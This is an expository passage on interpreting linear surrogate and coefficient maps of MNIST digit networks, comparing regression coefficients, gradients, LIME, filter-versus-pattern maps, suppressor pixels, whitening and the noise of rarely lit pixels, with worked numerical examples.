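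Individual pixels are nonetheless far from Gaussian. MNIST images have 150 non-zero pixels on average, according to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014), so about four-fifths of an average image is exactly zero. A Gaussian pixel with any spread has zero probability of being exactly zero, and it is sometimes negative, which a real pixel never is. The invented border pixel from the previous section is fully lit in one image in a hundred and otherwise dark. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative 46% of the time, and full brightness lies almost ten standard deviations above its mean, so the Gaussian version practically never produces the one event that matters for this pixel's coefficient.

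Stein's lemma fails for pixels that are either 0 or 1 because its proof uses the derivative of the Gaussian density, and these pixels have no smooth density. Regression compares the network's outputs at 0 and 1, while the gradient is the slope at one of those values, so the two can differ. The error in Belrose and Rigg's method may be smaller than this suggests, since a hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, and such sums are often closer to Gaussian than the individual pixels are.

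### Two on/off pixels

On/off pixels have a simple formula of their own when they are independent. The covariances between pixels are then zero, so each coefficient is that pixel's covariance with the output divided by its variance. If a pixel is lit with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), and its covariance with the output is p(1 − p) times the gap between the mean output when it is lit and when it is dark. The common factor cancels:

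coefficient = (mean output when the pixel is lit) − (mean output when it is dark)

For example, a network might take two such pixels, x1 and x2, each lit with probability p, and output ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. The mean output is 0 when x1 is dark and p when x1 is lit, because x2 is also lit with probability p. The coefficient of x1 is the difference between these means, p, and by symmetry x2 has the same coefficient. The intercept is the overall mean output minus each coefficient times its pixel's mean, or p² − 2(p × p) = −p².

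| Pixels lit | Network | Surrogate, p = 0.1 | Surrogate, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| One | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The same network gets coefficients of 0.1 on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second. Each surrogate is accurate for the images that are common in its own dataset. In the first dataset (p = 0.1), 81% of images have neither pixel lit, and the surrogate is off by 0.01 on them. In the second (p = 0.9), 81% have both lit, and the surrogate is again off by 0.01. An analyst who saw only the first dataset's coefficients might call the pixels unimportant, though lighting both always raises the network's output from 0 to 1.

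Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two pixels, x1 and x2, is lit, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units can compute this as ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If each pixel is lit independently with probability p, the mean output is 1 − p when x1 is lit and p when x1 is dark. The coefficient of x1 in the linear surrogate is the difference, 1 − 2p, and the coefficient of x2 is the same. Both are 0.8 at p = 0.1 and −0.8 at p = 0.9, so a lit pixel appears as evidence for an output of 1 in the first case and against it in the second, although the network is the same.

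At p = 0.5, both coefficients are zero, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 for every image and has an R-squared of 0. The two pixels still determine the output completely, and flipping either one always changes it. Lighting x1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is dark and lowers it by 1 when x2 is lit, so these effects average to zero. A coefficient near zero can therefore mean either that a pixel has no effect or that its effects depend on other pixels and average out.

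### Regression, gradients and LIME

The regression coefficient depends only on the network's outputs at the images in the dataset, while the average gradient depends on the network's slopes at those images. Two networks can have the same outputs on every image but different slopes. For example, 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) matches the original network's outputs, which are 1 when both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise, but its slope at the fully lit image is 2 instead of 1.

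LIME's coefficients answer a third question, about one image and its patches. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, as the number of altered copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values, for which they give an explicit formula. It becomes simple when LIME weights all copies equally:

LIME coefficient of a patch = 2 × (mean output when the patch is on − mean output over all copies)

Since each patch is on in half the copies, this equals the mean output with the patch on minus the mean output with it off. This is the formula for independent on/off pixels, with patches in place of pixels and p fixed at 0.5 by LIME's sampling. It explains the halves and quarters in the MNIST experiment described earlier. If the shape spans three patches, switching one on produces an output of 1 only when the other two are on, which happens in a quarter of the copies.

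The table compares the three quantities for either pixel in the two versions of the "both lit" network. For the LIME column, the image has both pixels lit, each pixel is its own patch, switched-off patches are black, and all copies have equal weight. The ReLU's slope at the kink in the first network is set to 0, as is common in software.

| Network and dataset | Regression coefficient | Average gradient | LIME coefficient |
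|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.5 |

LIME's result ignores how often the pixels are lit in the dataset, because LIME makes its own copies. It depends instead on the image and on what replaces a missing patch. Garreau and Mardaoui work this out exactly for a linear model:

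LIME coefficient of a patch = sum over its pixels of (model coefficient × (pixel value − replacement value))

One test applied a linear function to an MNIST image, with coefficients that grew towards the lower right corner. LIME still gave a coefficient of zero to a patch in a region of high coefficients, because the patch's pixels and their replacements were all black. A map of the function's own coefficients would be strongest in the lower right corner.

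The brightness used to replace a patch can even change the sign of the patch's LIME coefficient when the model and image stay the same. Suppose a patch has three pixels with brightness 1, 1 and 0, and the linear model's coefficients for them are 2, 1 and 5. If the replacement is black, the LIME coefficient is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If the replacement is the patch's average brightness of 2/3, which is LIME's default, the coefficient is 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = −2.33.

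Garreau and Mardaoui also find that, for smooth networks, a patch's LIME coefficient resembles a sum of integrated gradients over its pixels. An integrated gradient averages a pixel's slope along the straight path from the replacement image to the original, rather than taking the slope only at the original, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. In the "both lit" network, the path runs from both pixels dark to both lit. The first version has slope 1 over the second half of the path and the steeper version has slope 2 over the last quarter, so both average 0.5, the same as the LIME coefficient.

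The match is looser for large networks. Garreau and Mardaoui took the five patches with the highest coefficients under each method and divided the number of patches in both lists by the number that appeared in either list. This overlap averaged 0.99 for a one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10. For InceptionV3, a much deeper network trained on photographs, it was 0.35, well above the 0.05 expected by chance. The coefficients often differed considerably even where the lists agreed.

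### A test with known effects

Nobody knows the right coefficient for a pixel in a trained digit network, so these methods have to be checked on data where the right coefficients are known. *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), from the biotechnology company Arcadia Science, uses 10,000 simulated individuals, each with five traits and 64 genetic sites coded −1 or 1. Each trait is the sum of a separate effect for each site plus interactions between pairs of sites, with each site in at most one pair. The separate effects account for all the genetic variance in the first trait but only 12% in the fifth.

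A network with two hidden layers learned to predict the traits from the sites, with an R-squared of at least 0.97 on test individuals for every trait. Arcadia Science then computed the gradient for each test individual and averaged the results. The averages tracked the true separate effects very closely for all five traits, including the one dominated by interactions.

The inputs were as far from Gaussian as on/off pixels, so Stein's lemma does not explain this success. The design of the simulation does. With the other sites fixed, each trait is a straight line in any one site, so the slope at a point equals half the change across the whole jump from −1 to 1, which is two units long. For a site i whose partner is j, the average slope of the true trait is

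(separate effect of i) + (interaction of i and j) × (mean value of j)

Because the sites are independent, the regression coefficient equals the average gradient. Both forms of every site were equally common, so the mean value at site j was about zero and the interaction added almost nothing to the average gradient. If 90% of individuals had the value 1 at site j and the rest had −1, the mean would be 0.8. A separate effect of 1 and an interaction of −1 would then give an average gradient of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Arcadia Science acknowledges that a linear model fitted to the data could have recovered the separate effects just as easily.

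The individual gradients contain information that their average discards. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) explains that in a ReLU network without added constants, the gradient at an input, multiplied by that input, reproduces the output exactly. Each input thus has its own exact linear model, and together these models describe the network better than any single one. In the simulation, the gradient for a site with no partner should be the same in every individual, while the gradient for a site with a partner should switch between two values, with a variance equal to the square of the interaction. The measured variances followed this relationship but were about 0.8 times the expected values, which Arcadia Science attributes to a penalty on large weights during training.

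The "exactly one is lit" network at p = 0.5 computes a pure interaction of this kind. If its pixels are coded as −1 and 1, its output is (1 − x1 × x2)/2, and the slope for x1 is −0.5 in half the images and 0.5 in the other half. The average slope is zero, like the regression coefficient, but the spread of the slopes shows that x1 affects the output. In MNIST, neighbouring pixels vary together and most pixels are dark in most images, so neither an average gradient nor a regression coefficient separates a pixel's own effect from its interactions as cleanly as in the simulation.

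## When a coefficient map can be read as a template

It is natural to read a coefficient map as a template, an image whose pixel-by-pixel match with the input sets the score. On this reading, ink raises the digit's score where the coefficient is positive and lowers it where the coefficient is negative. For example, ink around the ring supports a 0 and ink in the middle suggests some other digit, so one would expect the map for 0 to have a positive ring and a negative centre.

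In an invented linear model of 3 by 3 pixel images, the eight outer pixels have a coefficient of 1, the centre pixel has −4, and the intercept is 0. A 0 that lights the whole outer ring and leaves the centre dark scores 8. A filled square scores 8 − 4 = 4, and a vertical stroke down the middle column scores 2 − 4 = −2. But half a ring with a dark centre also scores 4. A template adds up each pixel's contribution separately, so it cannot require a closed ring.

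The input that scores highest has every pixel with a positive coefficient at full brightness and every pixel with a negative coefficient dark, whatever the size of the coefficients. The map is therefore not a picture of that input either, since a faint positive patch in a corner of the map would be at full brightness in the input.

### Claims about the surrogate, the network and the digit

A negative coefficient at the centre of the map for 0 might lead an analyst to make any of three claims:

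- Brightening the centre lowers the surrogate's prediction.
- Brightening the centre lowers the network's logit for 0.
- Handwritten 0s have less ink in the centre than other digits do.

The claim about the surrogate is true by construction. The claim about the network needs evidence, because the coefficient is an average over a particular set of images and the surrogate may fit the network badly. The analyst can test the network claim by brightening the centre of some images and running the network again. Checking the claim about handwriting requires only labelled images.

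*ExplainerPFN* (2026), which presents a method for estimating each input's contribution to a prediction without access to the model, describes a similar tension between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". An explanation that is true to the model can use the model's output on any combination of inputs, including ones that never occur in practice. One that is true to the data fills in missing inputs with values that are plausible given the rest, so errors in estimating what is plausible affect the explanation. A linear surrogate shares features of both, since its coefficients depend on the dataset as well as the network.

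### Filters and patterns

The best-known argument against reading weights as a template comes from brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two experimental conditions apart from many measurement channels, then plot its weights to see where in the brain the difference lies. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, object that the weights are a filter, which extracts a signal from the channels. The neuroscientist wants a pattern, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, so a channel can get a large weight for either reason.

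In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus some interference, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the interference. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly. The weights, 1 and −1, are equally large even though the second channel contains no signal.

Another of their examples shows that the uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each condition, the variances and covariances are:

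| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Channel 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The weights of the best linear classifier are the inverse of this table times the difference between the two conditions' means, which is (3, 0). The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

weights = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

This is proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1. It gets that weight because it cancels noise in channel 1. Within a condition, the variance is 1.02 for channel 1 alone and 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 for channel 1 plus twice channel 2. The gap between the conditions is 3 in both cases. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues plot, the correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

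Multiplying the weights by the covariance table turns the filter into a pattern:

channel 1: 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 only. Strictly, the formula uses the covariance over both conditions together. If the conditions are equally common, combining them adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1 and changes the pattern's entry for that channel to 2.67, but the entry for channel 2 is still 0.

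If the inputs are uncorrelated, each pattern entry is the weight times that input's variance, so the weight map and the pattern map have the same sign at every pixel. If the variances are also equal, the maps are identical up to scale, and the weights can be read as a pattern.

### A suppressor pixel in handwriting

The pixels of a digit are strongly correlated because a pen stroke covers several neighbouring pixels. Almost anywhere in the image, a filter can therefore cancel unwanted variation in one pixel by subtracting another. Statisticians call an input that helps only in this way a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in photographs. In handwriting, the unwanted variation could plausibly come from the boldness of the pen.

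Suppose a network has to tell 3s from 5s in a dataset where bold 3s, light 3s, bold 5s and light 5s are equally common. One pixel, the stroke pixel, is brighter in 3s and in bold writing. Another, the boldness pixel, depends only on how bold the writing is.

| Image | Stroke pixel | Boldness pixel | Logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Bold 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
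| Bold 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The logit is 8 times the stroke pixel minus 8 times the boldness pixel, and a surrogate fitted to these images recovers both coefficients exactly. The boldness pixel has an average brightness of 0.25 for both digits, but someone who read the map as a picture of a 3 would conclude that ink there is typical of 5s.

The coefficient of −8 still describes the network correctly. If the boldness pixel in a thin 3 goes from 0 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the logit drops from 4 to 0. The edited image has the same two pixel values as a bold 5. Writing the same 3 with a bolder pen brightens both pixels and leaves the logit at 4. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input, since the model gives the input a weight but its output is statistically independent of that input.

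### The covariance map

For a surrogate, the pattern is the pixel covariance matrix C times the coefficients b. By the normal equations, C b = c, where c lists each pixel's covariance with the network's output, so the analyst can compute the pattern without fitting a regression. Each pixel has the same covariance with the surrogate's prediction as with the network's output, because the residuals are uncorrelated with every pixel.

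In the handwriting example, the stroke pixel has a variance of 0.125, the boldness pixel has a variance of 0.0625, and their covariance is also 0.0625. The pattern is

stroke pixel: 0.125 × 8 − 0.0625 × 8 = 0.5

boldness pixel: 0.0625 × 8 − 0.0625 × 8 = 0

The suppressor has disappeared. Haufe and colleagues derive the same identity for ordinary least squares in their paper on brain recordings. They conclude that a regression on all channels together predicts the target better than an analysis of one channel at a time, but is no easier to interpret.

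The list c can be drawn as an image, called a covariance map, which avoids some of the difficulties of coefficient maps. Two pixels that are always equally bright get the same value, and a pixel that is never lit gets 0 because it doesn't vary, not because of a solver convention. Rarely lit pixels get small values, so the map has little of the speckle that coefficient maps often show at the image edge. For example, the invented central and border pixels from earlier have coefficients of 2 and 5 but covariances of 0.5 and about 0.05.

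The identity does not hold exactly for ridge regression. Ridge coefficients satisfy (C + λI) b = c, where I is the identity matrix, so multiplying them by C gives c − λb. This is the covariance of the pixels with the surrogate's prediction, and it differs from c, their covariance with the network's output. An analyst who wants to describe the network should compute the covariance from the network's output directly.

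Haufe and colleagues also divide the pattern by the variance of the extracted signal, which rescales the whole map. Each entry is then the slope of a line that predicts the pixel from the score, the reverse of the usual regression. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the same transformation to a ridge model of bone strength and warns that the result is neither a causal effect nor a derivative. The warning also applies to digits, because reading a covariance map as a description of the network can be as misleading as reading a coefficient map as a picture of the digit.

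The next table illustrates this with three invented networks whose logits are linear in two neighbouring pixels, A and B. Each pixel has a variance of 0.2, and their covariance is 0.18, so their correlation is 0.9.

| Logit | Coefficients of A and B | Covariances of A and B with the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | 5 and 0 | 1.00 and 0.90 |
| 5A − 4B | 5 and −4 | 0.28 and 0.10 |
| 10A − 9B | 10 and −9 | 0.38 and 0 |

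The logit 5A doesn't depend on B, but the covariance map shows B almost as strongly as A because the two pixels are usually lit together. When the logit is 5A − 4B, B is negative in the coefficient map but positive in the covariance map. B tends to be bright in images with high logits, although brightening B alone lowers the logit. When the logit is 10A − 9B, B is a suppressor, and it is blank in the covariance map despite its large coefficient.

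### A simulation with a known pattern

Haufe and colleagues compared the maps on simulated data with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations, trained classifiers on them and measured how well each map correlated with the true signal pattern.

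| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on absolute size | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the condition | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the condition | 0.87 |

The penalties helped, but even the penalised classifiers gave large weights to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Ridge regression may likewise make a coefficient map smoother and more digit-like without removing suppressor pixels. The classifiers' weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because they depend on the noise covariances, which differed each time.

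The correlation map did worse than the covariance map because correlation divides by each channel's standard deviation. The distractor made the upper left corner more variable, which lowered the correlation there even though the signal was as strong as in the lower left. For digits, that division also enlarges the values of rarely lit pixels. But Haufe and colleagues consider correlation maps useful when a large artefact happens to vary slightly with the target, since the artefact can then dominate the covariances.

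This simulation favours patterns by design, because its data were built from a true pattern that a map could recover. Brain recordings have a comparable true pattern, because electrical activity spreads from its source to the electrodes in a way that physics can predict. When Haufe and colleagues analysed resting brain waves from 59 electrodes, a single source in the brain could account for each of five patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the corresponding filters were only 0.27 to 0.56. A digit network's logit doesn't produce the pixels the way a brain source produces the electrode signals, so a covariance map of a logit has only a statistical meaning.

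### Which map answers which question

Whether a filter or a pattern is the right map depends on the question. Haufe and colleagues describe a surgeon who must decide where to cut and could remove the wrong tissue by trusting the filter's weights. Someone studying a digit network often wants to know how the pixels determine the score. The filter is the right map for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to read it as a picture of handwriting.

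| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| How does the surrogate turn an image into a prediction? | Coefficient map |
| Which pixels tend to be brighter in images that get a high logit? | Covariance of each pixel with the logit |
| Which pixels are brighter in 3s than in other digits? | Mean image of the 3s minus the mean image of the rest |
| What happens to the logit when a pixel changes? | The network's output on edited images |

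The mean-image difference is proportional to each pixel's covariance with the true label, so for an accurate network it will probably look much like the map of each pixel's covariance with the logit. However, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that a map computed from the true labels would explain the task rather than the model.

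Comparing the coefficient map with the covariance map shows where the template reading is reasonable. If both are clearly negative in the hole of the 0, ink there lowers the surrogate's prediction and is also less common in images with a high logit for 0. The analyst can then treat the hole as part of the template, provided a check on edited images supports this. A large coefficient with a covariance near zero suggests a suppressor, while a pixel with a large covariance and a coefficient near zero may only be correlated with the pixels that matter to the surrogate.

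### How often weights mislead

These examples prove that weights can mislead badly, but not that they usually do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, reply that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient and divided them into trials of two imaginary conditions. They added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, so they knew which of the 38 usable channels contained it. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels, then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by weight.

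Channels without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak. In most cases, they were unlikely to rank in the top ten. Testing each channel separately, the approach closest to a covariance map, also produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a stand-in for the signal, but concede that it is hard to know whether this holds for a given problem.

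The result is only partly reassuring for digit maps. The experiment ranked channels by their average absolute weight, so a weight with the wrong sign counted as a success, but reading a map as a template depends on the signs. It also used one patient's recordings and didn't vary the correlation between channels, which creates suppressors. By analogy, a large, consistent feature such as the hole of a 0 is a strong signal and probably safe to read as part of a template. Small differences between similar digits, when slant and boldness also vary, are closer to the weak-signal cases.

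### Suppressor pixels in image explanations

Recent studies have looked for the same problem in explanations of nonlinear image classifiers. Several use XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped figure of four blocks lies on a noisy background. Since only the figure distinguishes the classes, a correct explanation should highlight only its pixels. One version of the benchmark has blurred background noise, which makes nearby pixels vary together. Background pixels next to the figure are then suppressors, because a classifier can use them to estimate the noise on top of the figure and subtract it.

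Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which applies the filter-to-pattern step to one image at a time. It first fits a local surrogate, for example with LIME. It then takes real images similar to the one in question and computes how each input varies with the surrogate's output across them. Their toy example has three inputs:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

Here s1 and s2 are signals, d is interference, and the correct class depends on the sign of s1 × s2. A classifier can compute (x1 − x3) × (x2 + x3), which removes the interference. At a point where s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the slopes of this function are 1, 2 and 1, so a local linear explanation gives the suppressor x3 the same importance as x1. But the covariances of x3 with the three inputs are v, −v and v, where v is the variance of d, so its covariance with the local surrogate is v × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0. This covariance is exactly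 zero only if all the data are weighted equally, and PatternLocal gives more weight to nearby cases. In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the importance of x3 was still close to zero.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two figures or when the figure could appear anywhere in any rotation. But with a movable figure on a blurred background, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes did worse, even though edge detectors don't use the classifier. PatternLocal also assumes that images are aligned with each other, which suits MNIST's centred digits better than ordinary photographs.

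One could also try to remove the correlations before training the classifier by whitening the images. Whitening is a linear transformation that replaces the pixels with uncorrelated ones of equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five such transformations, including one that only approximates whitening, with 16 explanation methods on small XAI-TRIS images. Three brought the average quality of the explanations almost up to the level for unblurred backgrounds. But the benefit varied considerably between explanation methods, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening gives no fundamental protection against suppressors.

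Whitening commonly multiplies the centred pixels by C^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance table. The linear surrogate's coefficients for the new pixels are then C^(−1/2) c, halfway between the covariance map c and the ordinary coefficient map C^(−1) c. In the handwriting example, this gives 1.79 for the stroke pixel and −0.89 for the boldness pixel, which is the suppressor. Relative to the stroke pixel, the boldness pixel's value is −1 in the coefficient map, −0.5 after whitening and 0 in the covariance map. Each whitened pixel is also a mixture of original pixels, so its coefficient no longer refers only to ink at one place.

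In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a further weakness of explanations of single images, using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. They then ran five popular explanation methods on test images with and without the watermark.

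All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training accounted for at most 3%. Yet the network trained on informative watermarks relied on them and performed much worse when they stopped being informative.

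A global coefficient map doesn't show this effect, because it doesn't depend on any single test image. The effect returns if an analyst multiplies the map by an image to show which pixels contributed to the image's score. The product is zero wherever the image is dark, so it takes the shape of the written digit even if the coefficients are random.

### White noise as an early test

Borji and Lin tested maps as templates in 2019. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, and it classified 99.2% of MNIST's test digits correctly. They fed it one million images of white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of the others, and averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit.

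This is reverse correlation, and with white noise it is equivalent to a regression without the correction that digit images need. Let the output be 1 if the network assigns a noise image to the digit 3, and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the share of noise images that it assigns to 3. The covariance of a pixel with this output is q times the difference between the pixel's mean brightness in those images and its mean in all the noise images. White-noise pixels are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², so C is σ² times the identity matrix and the least-squares coefficient is

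coefficient = (q / σ²) × (mean brightness in noise assigned to 3 − mean brightness in all noise)

For example, suppose each pixel's brightness is independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, and the network classifies 5% of these noise images as 3s. A pixel that averages 0.52 in those images and 0.50 overall has a coefficient of 0.05 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.012. The factor of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 is the same for every pixel, so the coefficient map is 0.6 times the difference between the average image classified as a 3 and the average of all the noise images. The filter and pattern also have the same shape, so no pixel gets a coefficient just for cancelling out variation in other pixels, as a suppressor would. But the map describes how the network responds to noise, and a nonlinear network may respond quite differently to handwriting.

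For the digits 0 to 7, Borji and Lin found it very easy to tell which digit the convolutional network's map represented. The noise maps of a logistic regression did not resemble digits, and neither did those of a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, the type most relevant here.

Borji and Lin measured how much information the maps carried by using them to classify real test digits. They multiplied each test image by each of the ten maps, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the digit whose map gave the largest total. They did the same with the mean training image of each digit and with the logistic regression's own weights. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

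| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network's noise maps | 25.8% |
| Logistic regression's noise maps | 47.6% |
| Mean digit images | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's weights | 83.8% |

The convolutional network's noise maps looked like digits, but they classified test digits less accurately than the logistic regression's noise maps, which didn't look like digits. A map's rate of agreement with its model can differ from the map's accuracy by at most the model's error rate. The convolutional network is wrong on 0.8% of test digits, so its maps agree with it on between 25.0% and 26.6% of them. The logistic regression is wrong on 7.54%, so its noise maps agree with it on between 40% and 55%. A map's resemblance to a digit is therefore weak evidence that it reproduces what the network does.

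The matching procedure may explain some of the low scores. It leaves out the constant that a linear classifier adds for each digit, which is probably why the logistic regression's weights score 83.8% here and 92.46% in the full classifier. It also ignores the factor q / σ², which differs between digits because the convolutional network assigned most of the noise to 8. The maps for digits it rarely assigned are noisier because they are based on fewer images. But both sets of noise maps went through the same procedure, so it doesn't obviously explain why the recognisable ones did worse.

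A map's resemblance to a digit can also come from the test images. Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with noise containing faint structure from the MNIST training images. The convolutional network's maps then looked more like digits, and their accuracy rose to 35.5%. But pixels in structured noise vary together, so a plain average is a pattern rather than a filter, and some of its resemblance to a digit may come from the noise.

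Another of their experiments tested whether adding a map to an image changes the network's answer. They blended real digits with the noise map of a target digit, giving the map 80% of the weight, and the network chose the target 21% of the time, about twice the chance rate. When they blended in the target's mean training image instead, the network chose the target 99% of the time, although this also changed the digits much more visibly.

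The noise maps were better at revealing planted features. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the 0s in a training set and relabelled those images as 1s. In a second training set, they put a c-shaped patch in the top right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. The networks trained on these sets classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified the patched ones, and their noise maps showed strong activity where the patches had been. The noise images contained neither digits nor patches, so this activity reflected something the networks had learned.

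## Why coefficients of rarely lit pixels are noisy

Coefficient maps often have some of their largest values where there is least ink. Near the edge of the image, strongly positive coefficients sit next to strongly negative ones, in a speckle that doesn't resemble part of a digit. The speckle may be an error in the surrogate, because too few images have ink there for the regression to estimate those coefficients reliably. Alternatively, it may correctly show that the network itself responds arbitrarily to ink there.

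### The standard error of a coefficient

If an analyst drew a new set of images and refitted the surrogate, every coefficient would change a little. The standard deviation of a coefficient over many such refits is its standard error. The textbook formula gives its square:

variance of a coefficient = (residual variance) / (number of images × pixel variance × share of that pixel's variance that the other pixels cannot predict)

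The denominator measures how much the pixel varies independently of the other pixels. A pixel that hardly varies, or that varies only along with its neighbours, gives the regression little information for estimating its coefficient.

Suppose there are 60,000 images and the residuals have a standard deviation of 2. A central pixel has a variance of 0.19, and an edge pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in six images and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.000025. Ignoring any correlation between pixels, the standard errors are

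central pixel: 2 / √(60,000 × 0.19) = 0.019

edge pixel: 2 / √(60,000 × 0.000025) = 1.6

The edge pixel's standard error is 87 times larger. Even if its true coefficient were zero, the fitted one could easily be anywhere between −3.2 and 3.2, and it would stand out on a map whose genuine coefficients are around 1.

Correlation between pixels raises both standard errors. If the other pixels predict 90% of the central pixel's variance, its standard error rises to 0.059, which is still small. Correlation also explains why the signs are mixed at the edge. Suppose a second edge pixel has the same variance as the first and a correlation of 0.9 with it, because the same few strokes light both. Each coefficient then has a standard error of 3.7, but the standard error is only 1.7 for their sum and 7.3 for their difference. The regression can therefore estimate the pixels' combined effect fairly well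 but not how to divide it between them, so coefficients of 4 and −4 would be unremarkable even if neither pixel affected the network's output.

### A pixel lit in a single image

With only one lit image, least squares can choose the pixel's coefficient to make that image's residual exactly zero, at no cost to the fit anywhere else. All the other coefficients come out as if the analyst had deleted the image. The pixel's coefficient is then

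(network's score for the image − prediction from the other pixels) / (pixel's brightness in the image)

For example, if the network's score is 7 and the other pixels predict 3, the leftover is 4. If the pixel's brightness is 0.2, its coefficient is 4 / 0.2 = 20. If the score were 1 instead, the coefficient would be −10. For the same leftover, fainter ink gives a coefficient further from zero, so a barely visible smudge can produce the most extreme value on the map. Because the coefficient is calculated from a single image, it gives no evidence about what ink at that pixel does in general.

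If the image lights two such pixels, with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the gap is still 4, the minimum-norm solution gives them coefficients of 4 and 8. The map looks less noisy, but both values still come from a single image.

### How a deterministic network produces noise

The textbook formula comes from a setting where measurements contain random error. A trained network has none, so the residuals here consist entirely of the nonlinear part of its response, which the surrogate leaves out. Buja and colleagues give the resulting error in a coefficient as

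(sum over images of adjusted pixel × nonlinear part) / (sum over images of adjusted pixel squared)

where the adjusted pixel is the part of the pixel's brightness that the other pixels cannot predict. Over the whole population of images the products average to zero. In a sample they don't quite cancel, and with six lit images they may not cancel at all.

Suppose the network ignores the edge pixel. The analyst fits the surrogate without that pixel, and the residuals in the six images where it is lit are 3, −1, 2, 4, −2 and 0, which average 1. Adding the pixel to the fit, again ignoring correlation, gives it a coefficient of 1 / 0.5 = 2. In another sample, the residuals in the six lit images might be −2, 1, −3, 0, −1 and −1, which would give a coefficient of −2.

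*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) argues that nonlinearity affects the estimates mainly by adding sampling variability, although statisticians often call it a source of bias. This variability is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as it is for ordinary measurement noise, so a hundred times as many images of the same kind would cut the edge pixel's standard error from 1.6 to 0.16.

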